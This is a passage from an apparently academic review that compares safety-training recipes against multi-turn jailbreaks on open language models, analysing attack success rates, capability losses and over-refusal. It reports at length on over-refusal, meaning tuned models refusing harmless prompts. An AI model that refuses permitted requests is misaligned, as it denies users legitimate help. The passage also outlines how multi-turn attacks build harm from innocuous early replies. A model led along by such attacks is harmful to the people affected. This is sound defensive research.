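### Training on the turns before the harm

RED QUEEN GUARD and SafeMTData train the model to answer safely at the point where it would otherwise have said something harmful. Two recipes from 2025 also change its replies earlier in the conversation.

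Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, score a reply by what follows from it. They take a conversation up to some turn, give the model two alternative replies, and let an attacking model continue the conversation from each. A reward model then scores both finished conversations for safety and helpfulness. If $r$ and $r'$ are the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ the scores of the conversations they led to, the loss is

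$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MTSA}}=\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\,(\Delta_r-\Delta_{r'})-(R-R')\Big)^2$$

As in DPO, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_{r'}$ are the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities, but here they are measured from the start of the current round of training. The positive number $\eta$ sets how large a change each unit of reward should produce.

In the detective novel example, the model might answer the question about the night of the murder with a complete list of everyone's whereabouts. Or it might give the list but add that it won't help work out the ending. If the first conversation ends with the murderer's name and the second does not, training makes the second reply more likely, although both replies are harmless in themselves.

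The MTSA loss has a target for the difference between the two changes, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. For example, if $1/\eta$ is 0.1 and the finished conversations score 0.8 and 0.3, the MTSA loss is zero when the difference is 5, and differences of 2 and 8 give equally large losses. Like the DPO loss, the MTSA loss depends only on the difference, so it does not stop both replies from becoming less likely.

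Guo and colleagues alternately trained the attacking model and the defended model for three rounds. Each round used 600 attack goals from a pool of 2,073 and 1,000 harmless prompts from a pool of 3,000. Continuing the conversations meant the whole process used about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

Guo and colleagues tested two models from 2023. Against the strongest version of their own attacker, the attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% for Zephyr-7B-beta and from 50.5% to 24.0% for Llama-2-7B-chat. They also tested Zephyr against two attacks by other groups. The success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% for ActorAttack and from 57.5% to 19.5% for RED QUEEN. They count both attacks as unfamiliar, but their own attacker also poses as an investigator, which is close to RED QUEEN's cover stories.

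MTSA's effect on capability was measured only with chat tests scored by judge models. After MTSA training, Zephyr's MT-Bench score moved from 6.76 to 6.78 and Llama-2's from 5.64 to 5.57. Their AlpacaEval scores fell by 0.9 and 1.2 points, respectively. In the same experiment, two earlier methods of training against an automated attacker, MART and HARM, lowered AlpacaEval scores by 3.5 to 7.3 points, so MTSA clearly did less damage to chat quality. But without tests of knowledge, arithmetic or code, these results don't fully support the claim that MTSA preserves general ability.

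Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) choose the earlier turns differently in *MUSE*. Their attack explores a tree of possible conversations and scores each turn's risk as the share of simulated conversations passing through it in which the attack succeeded. If it succeeded in 9 of 12, the risk is 0.75. Their defence, MUSE-D, runs DPO on the final turns of successful attacks and on intermediate turns whose risk exceeds a threshold. The rejected reply is the model's original, and the chosen reply is a safer version the model wrote when asked to reconsider. Many of the rejected intermediate replies would be harmless alone.

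They do not state how many pairs this produced. They report a threshold of 5, which cannot be right for a share that never exceeds 1, so it is also unclear how risky a turn had to be. They mention no ordinary chat in the training data.

Yan and colleagues made the pairs from conversations with Llama-3-8B and used them to tune that model and two others. Each cell below gives results for the original model, the model after standard DPO, and the model after MUSE-D, in that order. MUSE-A is the researchers' own attack.

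| Model | MUSE-A ASR (%) | ActorAttack ASR (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0 / 3.5 / 1.5 | 14.0 / 4.0 / 1.0 | 78.1 / 77.5 / 78.4 | 7.14 / 6.96 / 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.5 / 7.0 / 5.5 | 13.0 / 4.5 / 4.0 | 92.2 / 92.1 / 92.5 | 7.98 / 7.98 / 7.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 / 54.5 / 47.5 | 57.0 / 38.5 / 14.5 | 91.6 / 89.6 / 89.6 | 7.96 / 7.99 / 7.83 |

On the Llama models, standard DPO accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR). The gap between 3.5% and 1.5%, for example, is probably four attacks out of 200. MUSE-D's one large advantage was on Qwen against ActorAttack, where its ASR was 24 points lower than standard DPO's.

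Yan and colleagues report no statistically significant decline in capability. MMLU and GPQA scores stay within a point of their original values on every model. Qwen's two-point loss on GSM8K is borderline, and a paired comparison might find a real difference. Scores on MT-Bench, their only test with follow-up questions, fell after MUSE-D and were lower than after standard DPO on all three models. Most of these differences are tiny, but Llama-3-8B lost 0.43 points out of ten, so replacing intermediate replies may have made the model slightly worse at conversation.

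Their figures also show that ASRs are hard to compare across papers. ActorAttack succeeded against the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct 14% of the time in their tests and 79% in those of Ren and colleagues. Both groups took harmful goals from the same benchmark, but they ran the attack with different models and used different rules for success.

### Over-refusal, which only two groups tested

Jiang, Ren, Yan and their colleagues did not report how often their tuned models refuse harmless requests. The two groups that ran a suitable test, XSTest, published results that are hard to use.

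XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and, for contrast, 200 harmful ones. Rahman and colleagues list it among their safety tests and give one error rate per model. All six rates are multiples of 1/450 after rounding, so they probably count both refusals of harmless prompts and answers to harmful ones as errors. A model that refused everything would then have an error rate of 56%, and one that answered everything would have a rate of 44%.

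With XGuard-Train, the error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen. Llama made 18 more mistakes. If all 18 were wrong refusals, over-refusal rose by about seven points, but they could equally be harmful answers.

Guo and colleagues report two results that seem to contradict each other. In their main table, the XSTest score, where lower is better, fell from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama-2. But in the text they report that over-refusal increased by 5.62%, which they consider a modest drawback given the gain in safety. Both could be true if the score in the table also includes harmful prompts. In that case, the figure in the text is the better measure of over-refusal, and MTSA made the model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often.

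Neither group measured wrong refusals mid-conversation. This gap matters most for MTSA and MUSE-D, which deliberately change how a model replies before the user asks for anything harmful.

### Where the results agree

All five recipes reduced the success rate of the attack that produced their training data. The smallest reduction was about 40%, for Qwen with MUSE-D, and RED QUEEN GUARD cut the rate by more than 90% on every model. Protection against other groups' attacks was less reliable but usually substantial.

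The reported benchmark losses are mostly small. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge, the developers' own recipes changed scores by less than a point wherever they were measured. The clearest losses were in arithmetic, at 4.6 points with SafeMTData and 7 points for Qwen with XGuard-Train. Both recipes used SFT and probably about two-thirds ordinary data. RED QUEEN GUARD and MUSE-D used DPO, with no ordinary chat reported, and had smaller losses. But the training settings also differed, so this comparison isn't evidence against mixing in ordinary chat. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten to twenty times higher for the two SFT recipes than for RED QUEEN GUARD. Jiang and colleagues also never tested arithmetic.

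## What do comparisons on the same data show?

The five groups used different models, attacks and training data, so their results don't show how much of any capability loss or increase in over-refusal comes from the training method. Two other papers offer a better comparison because they apply several training methods to the same conversations. Both also measured over-refusal before and after training, which most of the dataset developers did not.

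### SFT and DPO on three small models

Lu and colleagues tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and, separately, with DPO. Both methods used the 1,680 SafeMTData dialogues and two ordinary UltraChat examples for each dialogue. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model's fixed parameters. The table shows some of the results, with attack success rate (ASR) measured for ActorAttack, the attack that produced the training dialogues.

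| Model | Training | ASR (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | PHTest refusals (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 13.7 | 68.3 | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 19.5 | 27.2 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 76.2 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 17.5 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 21.0 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
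| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 38.0 | 21.6 | 32.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 37.5 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 41.6 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 44.5 | 25.2 | 37.7 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 34.8 |

On Llama, DPO cut the attack success rate from 58.5% to 17.5%. The tuned model solved 46 fewer GSM8K problems, a drop of 3.5 points that is probably too large to be due to chance. It scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU and solved one fewer problem on HumanEval. Refusals rose far more than these scores fell. The model refused 50 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, up from 17, and its refusal rate on PHTest tripled.

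The arithmetic loss did not appear consistently on the other two models. After DPO, Qwen solved four more GSM8K problems (+0.3 points) and Mistral 28 fewer (−2.1 points), and either change could be chance. Mistral's loss of 1.2 points on MMLU is more likely to be real because that test is much larger. Refusals rose by almost the same amount on all three models, by 13 to 16 points on XSTest and 25 to 27 on PHTest.

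SFT had worse side effects than DPO. After SFT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral solved 38, 56 and 50 fewer GSM8K problems, respectively, and 8, 7 and 12 fewer HumanEval problems. Any one of the HumanEval drops could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three. All three SFT models also refused more than half of the PHTest prompts. But SFT protected Qwen and Mistral against ActorAttack better than DPO did, and protected Llama about as well.

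Training on conversations with either method also made the models comply with fewer direct harmful requests. Mistral originally complied with 56.7% of the direct requests in HarmBench, but with only 7.1% after SFT and 13.3% after DPO.

The random-refusal baseline described earlier gives a rough estimate of how much of the protection comes from recognizing attacks. If Llama had refused messages at random often enough to match DPO's refusal rate on PHTest, ActorAttack's success rate would have fallen to about 40%. The measured rate with DPO was 17.5%, so DPO did teach the model to tell attacks from harmless requests.

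SFT on Mistral does much worse. Random refusals at the tuned model's PHTest refusal rate would give attack success rates of about 33% for ActorAttack, 24% for RedQueen and 19% for Crescendo. The measured rates were 37.5%, 22% and 18%. Using the XSTest refusal rate gives nearly the same result, but the tuned model beats the random baseline when the rate comes from OKTest or OR-Bench. Judged by two of the four tests, SFT mostly made Mistral more likely to refuse prompts in general.

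Lu and colleagues overstate some of these costs, judging by their own figures. They write that SFT, DPO and gradient ascent tend to severely reduce general capability, but no capability score fell by more than 3.5 points after DPO. They give a relative loss of about 20% in coding after SFT, which is correct only for Mistral; Llama lost 8% and Qwen 5%. They also write that every existing method pushed Llama's refusals on PHTest above 40%, but gradient ascent raised them only to 35.3%. They describe gradient ascent as leading to refusal rates above 50% on all four tests, but this was true only for Qwen.

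A further experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of multi-turn training data. Lu and colleagues used circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, to train each model on single harmful requests, then trained it again from the start with multi-turn attacks added. On Llama, the added data lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 36.5% to 16.5% but doubled refusals on PHTest, from 26% to 52%. On Qwen, the success rate fell from 63.0% to 15.5% and PHTest refusals rose from 14.7% to 43.7%. Arithmetic accuracy, measured on GSM8K, barely changed on either model.

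### Five methods on identical conversations

Ma and colleagues compared more methods, on newer models. Half of their training conversations were attacks of five kinds, and half were ordinary UltraChat dialogues of similar form and length, included to limit over-refusal. They used these conversations to train models with each method, including MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary. The table gives the average share of safe replies over five sets of attacks, as judged by GPT-5-mini, so 80% corresponds to an ASR of 20%. Capability is the average score on six tests.

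| Model | Training | Safe replies (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | XSB refusals (%) | Capability (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 66.3 | 6.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 75.9 | 14.0 | 45.6 | 65.0 | 5.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 69.4 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 66.4 | 6.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MTSA | 69.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 | 66.4 | 6.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MUSE-D | 67.2 | 8.4 | 33.2 | 66.4 | 6.27 |
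| Llama-3.1-8B | X-Boundary | 86.3 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 66.0 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 65.0 | 6.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 59.9 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 65.9 | 7.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 80.2 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 64.2 | 5.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | MTSA | 84.8 | 38.4 | 53.5 | 64.2 | 5.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | MUSE-D | 85.7 | 20.4 | 40.9 | 64.4 | 5.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | X-Boundary | 64.6 | 18.8 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 5.69 |

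DPO affected the two models very differently. It raised Qwen's safe rate by 34 points, but the tuned model refused 47 more of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest and 81 more of the 340 in XSB. It raised Llama's safe rate by only 9.5 points, and the tuned model refused one more XSTest prompt and 15 more XSB prompts. Both increases in Llama's refusals are small enough to be chance.

The difference between Llama and Qwen may come mostly from the training settings. Ma and colleagues started with the settings that each method's developers had published, and kept them for Llama. On Qwen, those settings produced a DPO model that scored no better than the original, so they raised the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ and trained for eight passes over the data. They did not report results for Llama with the stronger settings. DPO may have shown few side effects on Llama only because it changed the model so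 little.

MTSA and MUSE-D follow the same pattern. On Llama, they improved safety by 7 to 9 points, and refusals rose little or not at all. On Qwen, again after changes to the settings, they improved safety by about 39 points and refusals rose steeply. For MUSE-D, Ma and colleagues switched from the original data mixture, in which 32% of the chosen replies were refusals, to a part of the data in which 89% were. Training on such pairs could easily teach a model to refuse by default.

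Even the successful methods failed to block many attacks. On MHJ, the set of human-written attacks included in the average, the DPO-tuned Qwen gave safe replies 53.6% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the original model.

DPO also greatly improved Qwen's average safe rate under the five judges other than GPT-5-mini, by 21 to 36 points. Llama's gain was 4.7 to 6.7 points under those judges, compared with 9.5 under GPT-5-mini, so DPO's modest benefit for Llama may be even smaller.

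Ma and colleagues conclude that no method meaningfully changed capability. DPO lowered Qwen's average score by 0.8 points, and about two-thirds of that came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. Qwen lost 3.1 points on IFEval but only 0.6 on GSM8K. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the loss is 17 prompts and could be chance. But MTSA and MUSE-D also lowered Qwen's IFEval score, by 2.4 and 2.2 points, so a small real effect is possible.

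SFT on Llama is the most likely exception to their conclusion. The model's average score fell by 1.3 points, and its scores fell by 3.3 points on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and by 1.4 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a 1.4-point drop is unlikely to be chance. The model's GSM8K score did not change, although SFT lowered GSM8K scores by about three to four points for all three models in Lu and colleagues' comparison. All these figures may understate what a user would notice, because the six tests bypass the chat template.

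The MT-Bench chat scores are less consistent. SFT lowered Llama's score by about half a point, which is within the margin of error, but raised Qwen's by almost one and a half points, which exceeds it. The SFT data included the model's own helpful replies to ordinary messages, and training on these may have improved Qwen's conversation while the refusals made it more cautious. The same training run can therefore make a model more useful on ordinary requests and less useful on boundary-safe ones.

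### How refusals grow with safety

In both comparisons, refusals usually rose by many more points than capability fell, and they tended to rise most where safety improved most. Ma and colleagues trained eight versions of each model, including two with versions of their own defence and one with SDGO, a method that rewards a model according to its own judgments of what is harmful. Across the eight Llama models, the correlation between the average safe rate and refusals on XSB is 0.96.

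For Qwen, the correlation between safety gains and refusals of harmless prompts is 0.72, but it drops to 0.35 without SDGO, which hardly changed either measure. Among the methods that had some effect on Qwen, the safety gain only weakly predicts how many harmless prompts the model refuses.

Refusing more is not enough to make a model safe, and some methods improve safety more than others for a similar rate of over-refusal. Qwen refused about 40% of XSB prompts after either SFT or DPO, but DPO raised safety by 34 points and SFT by only 14. MUSE-D made Qwen somewhat safer than DPO did, with fewer refusals on XSTest and about as many on XSB. X-Boundary did badly on both safety and over-refusal, with a safe rate of 64.6% and 49.1% of XSB prompts refused.

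Dividing the rise in refusals by the fall in attack success rate (ASR) gives a rough measure of how much over-refusal accompanies each gain in safety. In Lu and colleagues' tests, averaged over three attacks and four sets of harmless prompts, SFT added 9.3 points of refusals on Llama, 8.7 on Qwen and 12.4 on Mistral for each ten-point cut in ASR. DPO added 6.4, 4.3 and 8.1. In Ma and colleagues' tests, using XSB, SFT added 9.8 points on Llama and 18.3 on Qwen for the same cut, and DPO added 4.6 and 7.0. DPO added fewer refusals relative to the cut in ASR on all five models, although the two papers used different data and different tests of over-refusal.

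The same trade-off appears within a single training run, though its size may change as training continues. Lu and colleagues tested Llama every 100 training steps and found that ASR fell steadily while refusals rose and mathematics and coding scores gradually declined. When Li and colleagues varied one setting of token-level TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B, the values that gave lower multi-turn ASR also produced more refusals of safe prompts. Developers can therefore control over-refusal to some extent by deciding how far to train.

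Ma and colleagues' own defence, which makes the model state a decision to comply or refuse before it replies, also increases over-refusal. Its safest version on Qwen had an average safe rate of 93.4% and refused 26.4% of XSTest prompts and 56.8% of XSB prompts. For the safest version on Llama, the corresponding figures were 92.9%, 21.6% and 50.0%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the rise in over-refusal as a real drawback.

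Whether over-refusal also affects users more than the loss in capability depends on what they ask. Most people send few messages like the boundary-safe prompts in XSTest and PHTest. Suppose 1 in 100 messages to a model resembles a PHTest prompt and 1 in 10 resembles a GSM8K problem. Based on the DPO results for Llama-3-8B, in every 10,000 messages the model would wrongly refuse about 27 more and give wrong answers to about 35 more arithmetic problems. The balance would be very different for a service that answers questions about medicines.

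### Comparisons by authors of rival methods

Both papers introduce a new defence, and their authors chose the settings for the methods they compared it with. *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* (Boulesteix and Eugster, 2012) explains why such comparisons tend to favour the new method. Researchers adapt their own method to the test data while they develop it, and look harder for errors when it does badly than when a competitor does. They may also unintentionally give competitors poor settings. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) cites a survey of methods for processing molecular data, which found that papers introducing a method rated it more highly than later, more neutral papers did.

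The objection partly applies to Lu and colleagues' comparison. They trained SFT and DPO with one fixed setting each, but searched for the best amount of boundary-safe data for X-Boundary on each model. SFT and DPO were trained on ordinary chat data and no boundary-safe data. X-Boundary's advantage in over-refusal therefore comes partly from data the other methods didn't use, and the comparison can't show how well DPO would have done with that data.

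Another weakness is that Lu and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT than for DPO. DPO normally needs a lower rate, but the difference may still explain part of SFT's greater side effects. Outside safety, *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared several variants of LoRA on commonsense questions and found that they reached similar accuracy once each had a suitable learning rate. One variant needed a rate more than ten times lower than standard LoRA's, so a comparison at a single shared rate could have ranked them wrongly.

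Ma and colleagues put more effort into adjusting the competing methods, at least on Qwen. Without their changes, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary would have scored about the same as the untrained model, making their own defence look better by comparison. But they adjusted these methods until they worked, and did not publish a search for the settings that gave the most safety for the fewest refusals. A gentler DPO run might have kept much of the 34-point gain with fewer than 81 extra refusals on XSB.

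X-Boundary offers a partial check on this kind of bias because both groups tested it. When its developers trained Llama-3-8B with it, XSTest refusals rose by 1.6 points, from 6.8% to 8.4%. When Ma and colleagues used it, refusals rose by 6.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.0% to 16.8%, and by 11.6 points on Qwen3-8B. The method did better in its developers' tests, as such bias would lead us to expect. But the models and training conversations also differed, and Ma and colleagues may have used the method less well than its developers could, because they had to convert their data to its format and adjust its loss.

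The objection applies less to the comparison between SFT and DPO, because neither group invented either method. Boulesteix and Eugster note that the bias towards a new method has little effect on comparisons among its competitors, though all of them may do worse than they would with proper attention. The finding that DPO adds fewer refusals than SFT is therefore better supported than X-Boundary's lead over DPO. It still calls for caution, because the learning rates were unequal and each result comes from a single set of training choices.

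The small capability losses after DPO are also hard to attribute to bias. Lu and colleagues wanted to show that existing methods damage capability, so they would have had no reason to understate the losses from DPO. Yet they measured almost no damage on Qwen. Poor settings could have exaggerated the losses on Llama and Mistral, but the main reason to doubt the low figures is that the tests may not have been able to detect a loss.

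A third group found much the same pattern for single-turn jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared DPO with bias-augmented consistency training, an earlier method that trains a model to respond the same way with and without misleading text in the prompt. DPO often cut ASR as much or more, but with a larger loss of helpfulness. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods made the model considerably less willing to answer harmless prompts. The experiments left out the usual boundary-safe training examples, and the paper predicts that adding them would address the over-refusal. The paper also introduces a new method, so the same objection applies to its comparison.

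That expectation affects how to read the DPO figures in all three papers. None of them used the boundary-safe examples that a developer would normally include in DPO training, so the measured refusal rates are probably higher than a carefully tuned DPO model would need to have. Ma and colleagues included an equal share of ordinary conversations, but refusals still rose on Qwen, which suggests that everyday chat is a poor substitute for boundary-safe examples.

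## What happens when latent-risk turns are left out of the training data?

MTSA and MUSE-D change some of a model's harmless early replies to give attacks less to build on. But ordinary users receive those replies too, so the change could make the model less useful in conversations that were never going to turn harmful.

Turn-credit TRACE, a May 2026 method unrelated to Li and colleagues' token-level TRACE, provides a more direct test. Its developers trained one model with the earlier replies and another without them. They conclude that including the earlier replies improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the two models' results are too close to support this.

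### Latent-risk and direct-harm turns

The developers started from 5,000 harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and collected 4,464 conversations in which an automated attack succeeded. In each conversation, they hid one earlier exchange at a time and checked whether the final reply was still harmful. If it wasn't, the attack had depended on the hidden exchange. They found 2,528 attack-critical turns this way.

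In the detective novel example, suppose the model can still name the murderer when the exchange listing the characters is hidden, but not when the exchange giving their whereabouts on the night of the murder is hidden. Then only the second exchange is critical. The check is approximate because two exchanges may contain the same clue, in which case hiding just one of them changes nothing.

The developers next used Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless, to sort the turns of each conversation $i$ into two sets:

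$$\mathcal{L}_i=\{t\in\mathcal{C}_i : G_t=0,\ R_t=0\},\qquad \mathcal{H}_i=\{t\in\mathcal{C}_i : G_t=1\}\cup\{T_i\}$$

- $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of attack-critical turns, and $T_i$ is the last turn.
- $G_t$ is 1 if the reply at turn $t$ is harmful in itself, and 0 otherwise.
- $R_t$ is 1 if that reply is a refusal, and 0 otherwise.

The set $\mathcal{L}_i$ holds the latent-risk turns, which the attack needs to succeed even though the model's replies to them are harmless on their own. The set $\mathcal{H}_i$ holds the direct-harm turns, which are the last step of the attack and any critical turn where the model had already given a harmful reply. Critical turns where the model had refused are in neither set, since a safe refusal is not useful as a rejected reply.

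This gave 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns. The counts are slightly inconsistent. If 4,464 of the direct-harm turns are last turns, the other 313 must be critical turns. Adding the latent-risk turns gives 2,561 critical turns, 33 more than the 2,528 reported. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results.

Each turn became one preference pair, with the model's original reply as the rejected one. A language model wrote the chosen reply, following different instructions for the two sets. For a direct-harm turn, it refused, briefly explained the risk and, where appropriate, offered a safe alternative. For a latent-risk turn, it still answered the question but left out details that would make later misuse easier, and it stated what the information was for. It could refuse a latent-risk turn only if the question itself required a refusal.

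For the question about the night of the murder, a chosen reply of this kind might list where everyone claimed to be, without saying which claims turn out to be false, and add that the list is meant to help readers follow the plot.

The language model that rewrote the latent-risk replies had access to the harmful goal behind the conversation, so it could select which details to leave out. The tuned model doesn't have that information, and at the third message its input contains only messages that a book club might also have sent. If it has been trained to withhold details and add a warning at that point, it will probably do the same for the book club.

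MUSE-D's rewriting model also had access to the harmful goal, but Yan and colleagues told it to write a safer reply that stresses the importance of safety. The TRACE instructions put much more weight on answering the question, so they should do less damage to ordinary conversation. Nobody has tested this by applying both sets of instructions to the same turns.

Training on the latent-risk pairs is also risky, because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected reply, which in these pairs is harmless and helpful. The chosen reply answers the same question and may be very similar to the rejected one. Razin and colleagues traced most of the unintended effects of preference training to pairs with similar replies.

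### Results with and without the latent-risk turns

The developers used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 7,025 pairs, and trained a second version on the direct-harm pairs alone. For comparison, they tuned the model on SafeMTData with SFT and on the published MUSE-D data with DPO. They tested every model with ActorAttack, MUSE-A and their own attack.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR (%) | MUSE-A ASR (%) | TRACE attack ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) |
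|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17 | 51.57 | 87.84 | 62.19 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 34.2 |
| SafeMTData | 3.14 | 9.43 | 28.30 | 13.62 | 73.5 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| MUSE-D | 30.81 | 6.28 | 50.94 | 29.34 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 32.8 |
| TRACE, direct-harm only | 17.61 | 1.26 | 10.06 | 9.64 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 32.0 |
| TRACE, both kinds | 15.72 | 1.89 | 9.43 | 9.01 | 73.5 | 84.5 | 35.6 |

The published mean attack success rate for the untuned model is 58.63%, but its three rates average 62.19%, the figure in the table. The published mean would be right if the third rate were 77.15%, so that mean may be left over from an earlier version of the test. The error doesn't affect the comparison between the two TRACE models.

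Both TRACE models resist attacks far better than the original model. Each of the three attacks was used to produce the training data for one of the recipes, so a fairer comparison leaves out each recipe's own attack. The mean attack success rate on the other two is 18.9% for SafeMTData, 40.9% for MUSE-D, 9.4% for TRACE with only direct-harm turns, and 8.8% for TRACE with both kinds. The TRACE data gave the best protection against attacks that weren't used to produce the training data, and almost all of that protection remained without the latent-risk turns.

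Over all three attacks, the direct-harm pairs alone lowered the mean ASR by 52.6 points. Adding the latent-risk pairs lowered it by another 0.6.

The percentages are consistent with a test of 159 harmful goals per attack method, or 477 attempts on each model. That would mean 46 attempts succeeded against the model trained without latent-risk turns and 43 against the model trained with them. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, three times the difference.

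A paired comparison could be more precise, but it could not make this result statistically significant. The latent-risk model did better by three attacks on ActorAttack and by one on the TRACE attack, and worse by one on MUSE-A, so the two models' outcomes must have differed on at least five attacks. If they differed on exactly five, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. If they differed on more, the evidence would be weaker.

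The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from latent-risk turns. An approximate 95% interval for their effect runs from a four-point reduction in ASR to a three-point increase, and a four-point reduction would be worth having when only 9.64% of attacks succeed.

The developers also report that latent-risk turns reduced the success rate of single-turn attacks from 8.67% to 8.33% on DAN, a set of real jailbreak prompts, and from 8.01% to 7.72% on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest. If the sets contain 300 and 337 prompts, as the percentages suggest, each difference is a single prompt. Neither model complied with any of WildGuardTest's plainly worded harmful requests.

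In the same test, the model trained on SafeMTData unexpectedly complied with more of the plainly worded requests than the untuned model did (8.98% versus 3.88%). An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on the same dialogues, so the effect may depend on the training settings or on the ordinary chat data mixed in.

### Differences in capability

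On GSM8K, the model trained with latent-risk turns scored 84.5% and the one trained without them scored 83.5%. All five scores in the table are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests the developers used 200 of the 1,319 problems. The gap would then be two problems. If they used the full test, it would be about 13 problems, which is still less than one standard error.

The untuned model scored 86.5%. The model tuned with latent-risk turns scored 2.0 points lower, and the one tuned without them scored 3.0 points lower. On 200 problems, those losses amount to four and six problems, and either could be chance. If the losses were the same on all 1,319 problems, the 3.0-point loss would be just over two standard errors and the 2.0-point loss somewhat under two.

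The gap on GPQA is larger, at 35.6% against 32.0%, and the developers point to it as an improvement. GPQA's main set has 448 questions and its harder subset has 198, so the gap is about 16 or 7 questions, depending on which they used. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points for the main set and 4.8 for the subset, so the 3.6-point gap could easily be chance. On the main set, a paired comparison would reach two standard errors only if there were no more than about 65 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. That is possible, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many answers may differ by chance.

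Latent-risk training also appears to have raised the GPQA score above the untuned model's 34.2%. The gain is about six questions on the main set, and there is no obvious reason why learning to limit replies in risky conversations would make a model better at physics.

The model trained with latent-risk turns did better on six of the nine tests, worse on one and equally well on two, but these small differences are weak evidence for the developers' conclusion. Even if the seven tests with a difference were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. They are not independent, because all of them compare the same two models. If one training run happened to turn out slightly better, that model could do better on several tests at once.

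### What else changed when the latent-risk turns were removed

Even a large difference between the two models would have been hard to interpret, because leaving out the 2,248 latent-risk pairs reduced the training data by 32%. If both models made the same number of passes over their data, the one without latent-risk turns also trained for 32% fewer steps. Lu and colleagues found that ASR keeps falling as safety training continues, so extra training alone could explain the slightly lower ASR of the model trained with latent-risk turns.

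Removing the latent-risk turns also changed the preferred replies. About a third of them answered the user's question when the data included both kinds of turn, but with direct-harm turns alone, all of them were refusals or redirections to something safer. Training a model to prefer only such replies may make it more reluctant to answer in general, and examples of helpful replies could counteract this even if they had nothing to do with attacks. Any benefit of the latent-risk turns might therefore come from the helpful replies, and turns from harmless conversations might work just as well.

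There is some evidence that this proportion matters. MUSE-D made Qwen3-8B safer, and more prone to over-refusal, only after Ma and colleagues switched to data made up mostly of refusals. The two data sets also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about TRACE.

Leaving out the latent-risk turns also left the model with very little training on how to reply early in a conversation. Latent-risk turns come before the end of a conversation, whereas at least nine in ten direct-harm turns are probably last turns. The model's early replies might stay unchanged, which would be good for ordinary users, or the refusals it learned for last turns might spread to earlier ones.

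### The missing test of over-refusal

The developers say that distinguishing the two kinds of turn lets the model intervene earlier "while avoiding unnecessary over-refusal". But they did not test any of their models for over-refusal, and their capability tests cannot replace such a test.

They had suitable prompts to hand. WildJailbreak, the source of their 5,000 harmful requests, also includes harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal.

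The developers plausibly reason that latent-risk pairs might reduce over-refusal by showing the model that it should answer an innocent question even when the conversation has an uncomfortable direction. Without these pairs, the model might learn to refuse whenever a conversation resembles the build-up to an attack.

But the same pairs train the model away from its original, fully helpful replies. A user who asks about household chemicals in order to store them safely may get a shorter answer and a reminder to use the information only for legitimate purposes. An over-refusal test would count that as a full answer. To measure this loss, researchers would need to check how much of the useful information remains, as Zheng and colleagues do with the checklists in CarryOnBench.

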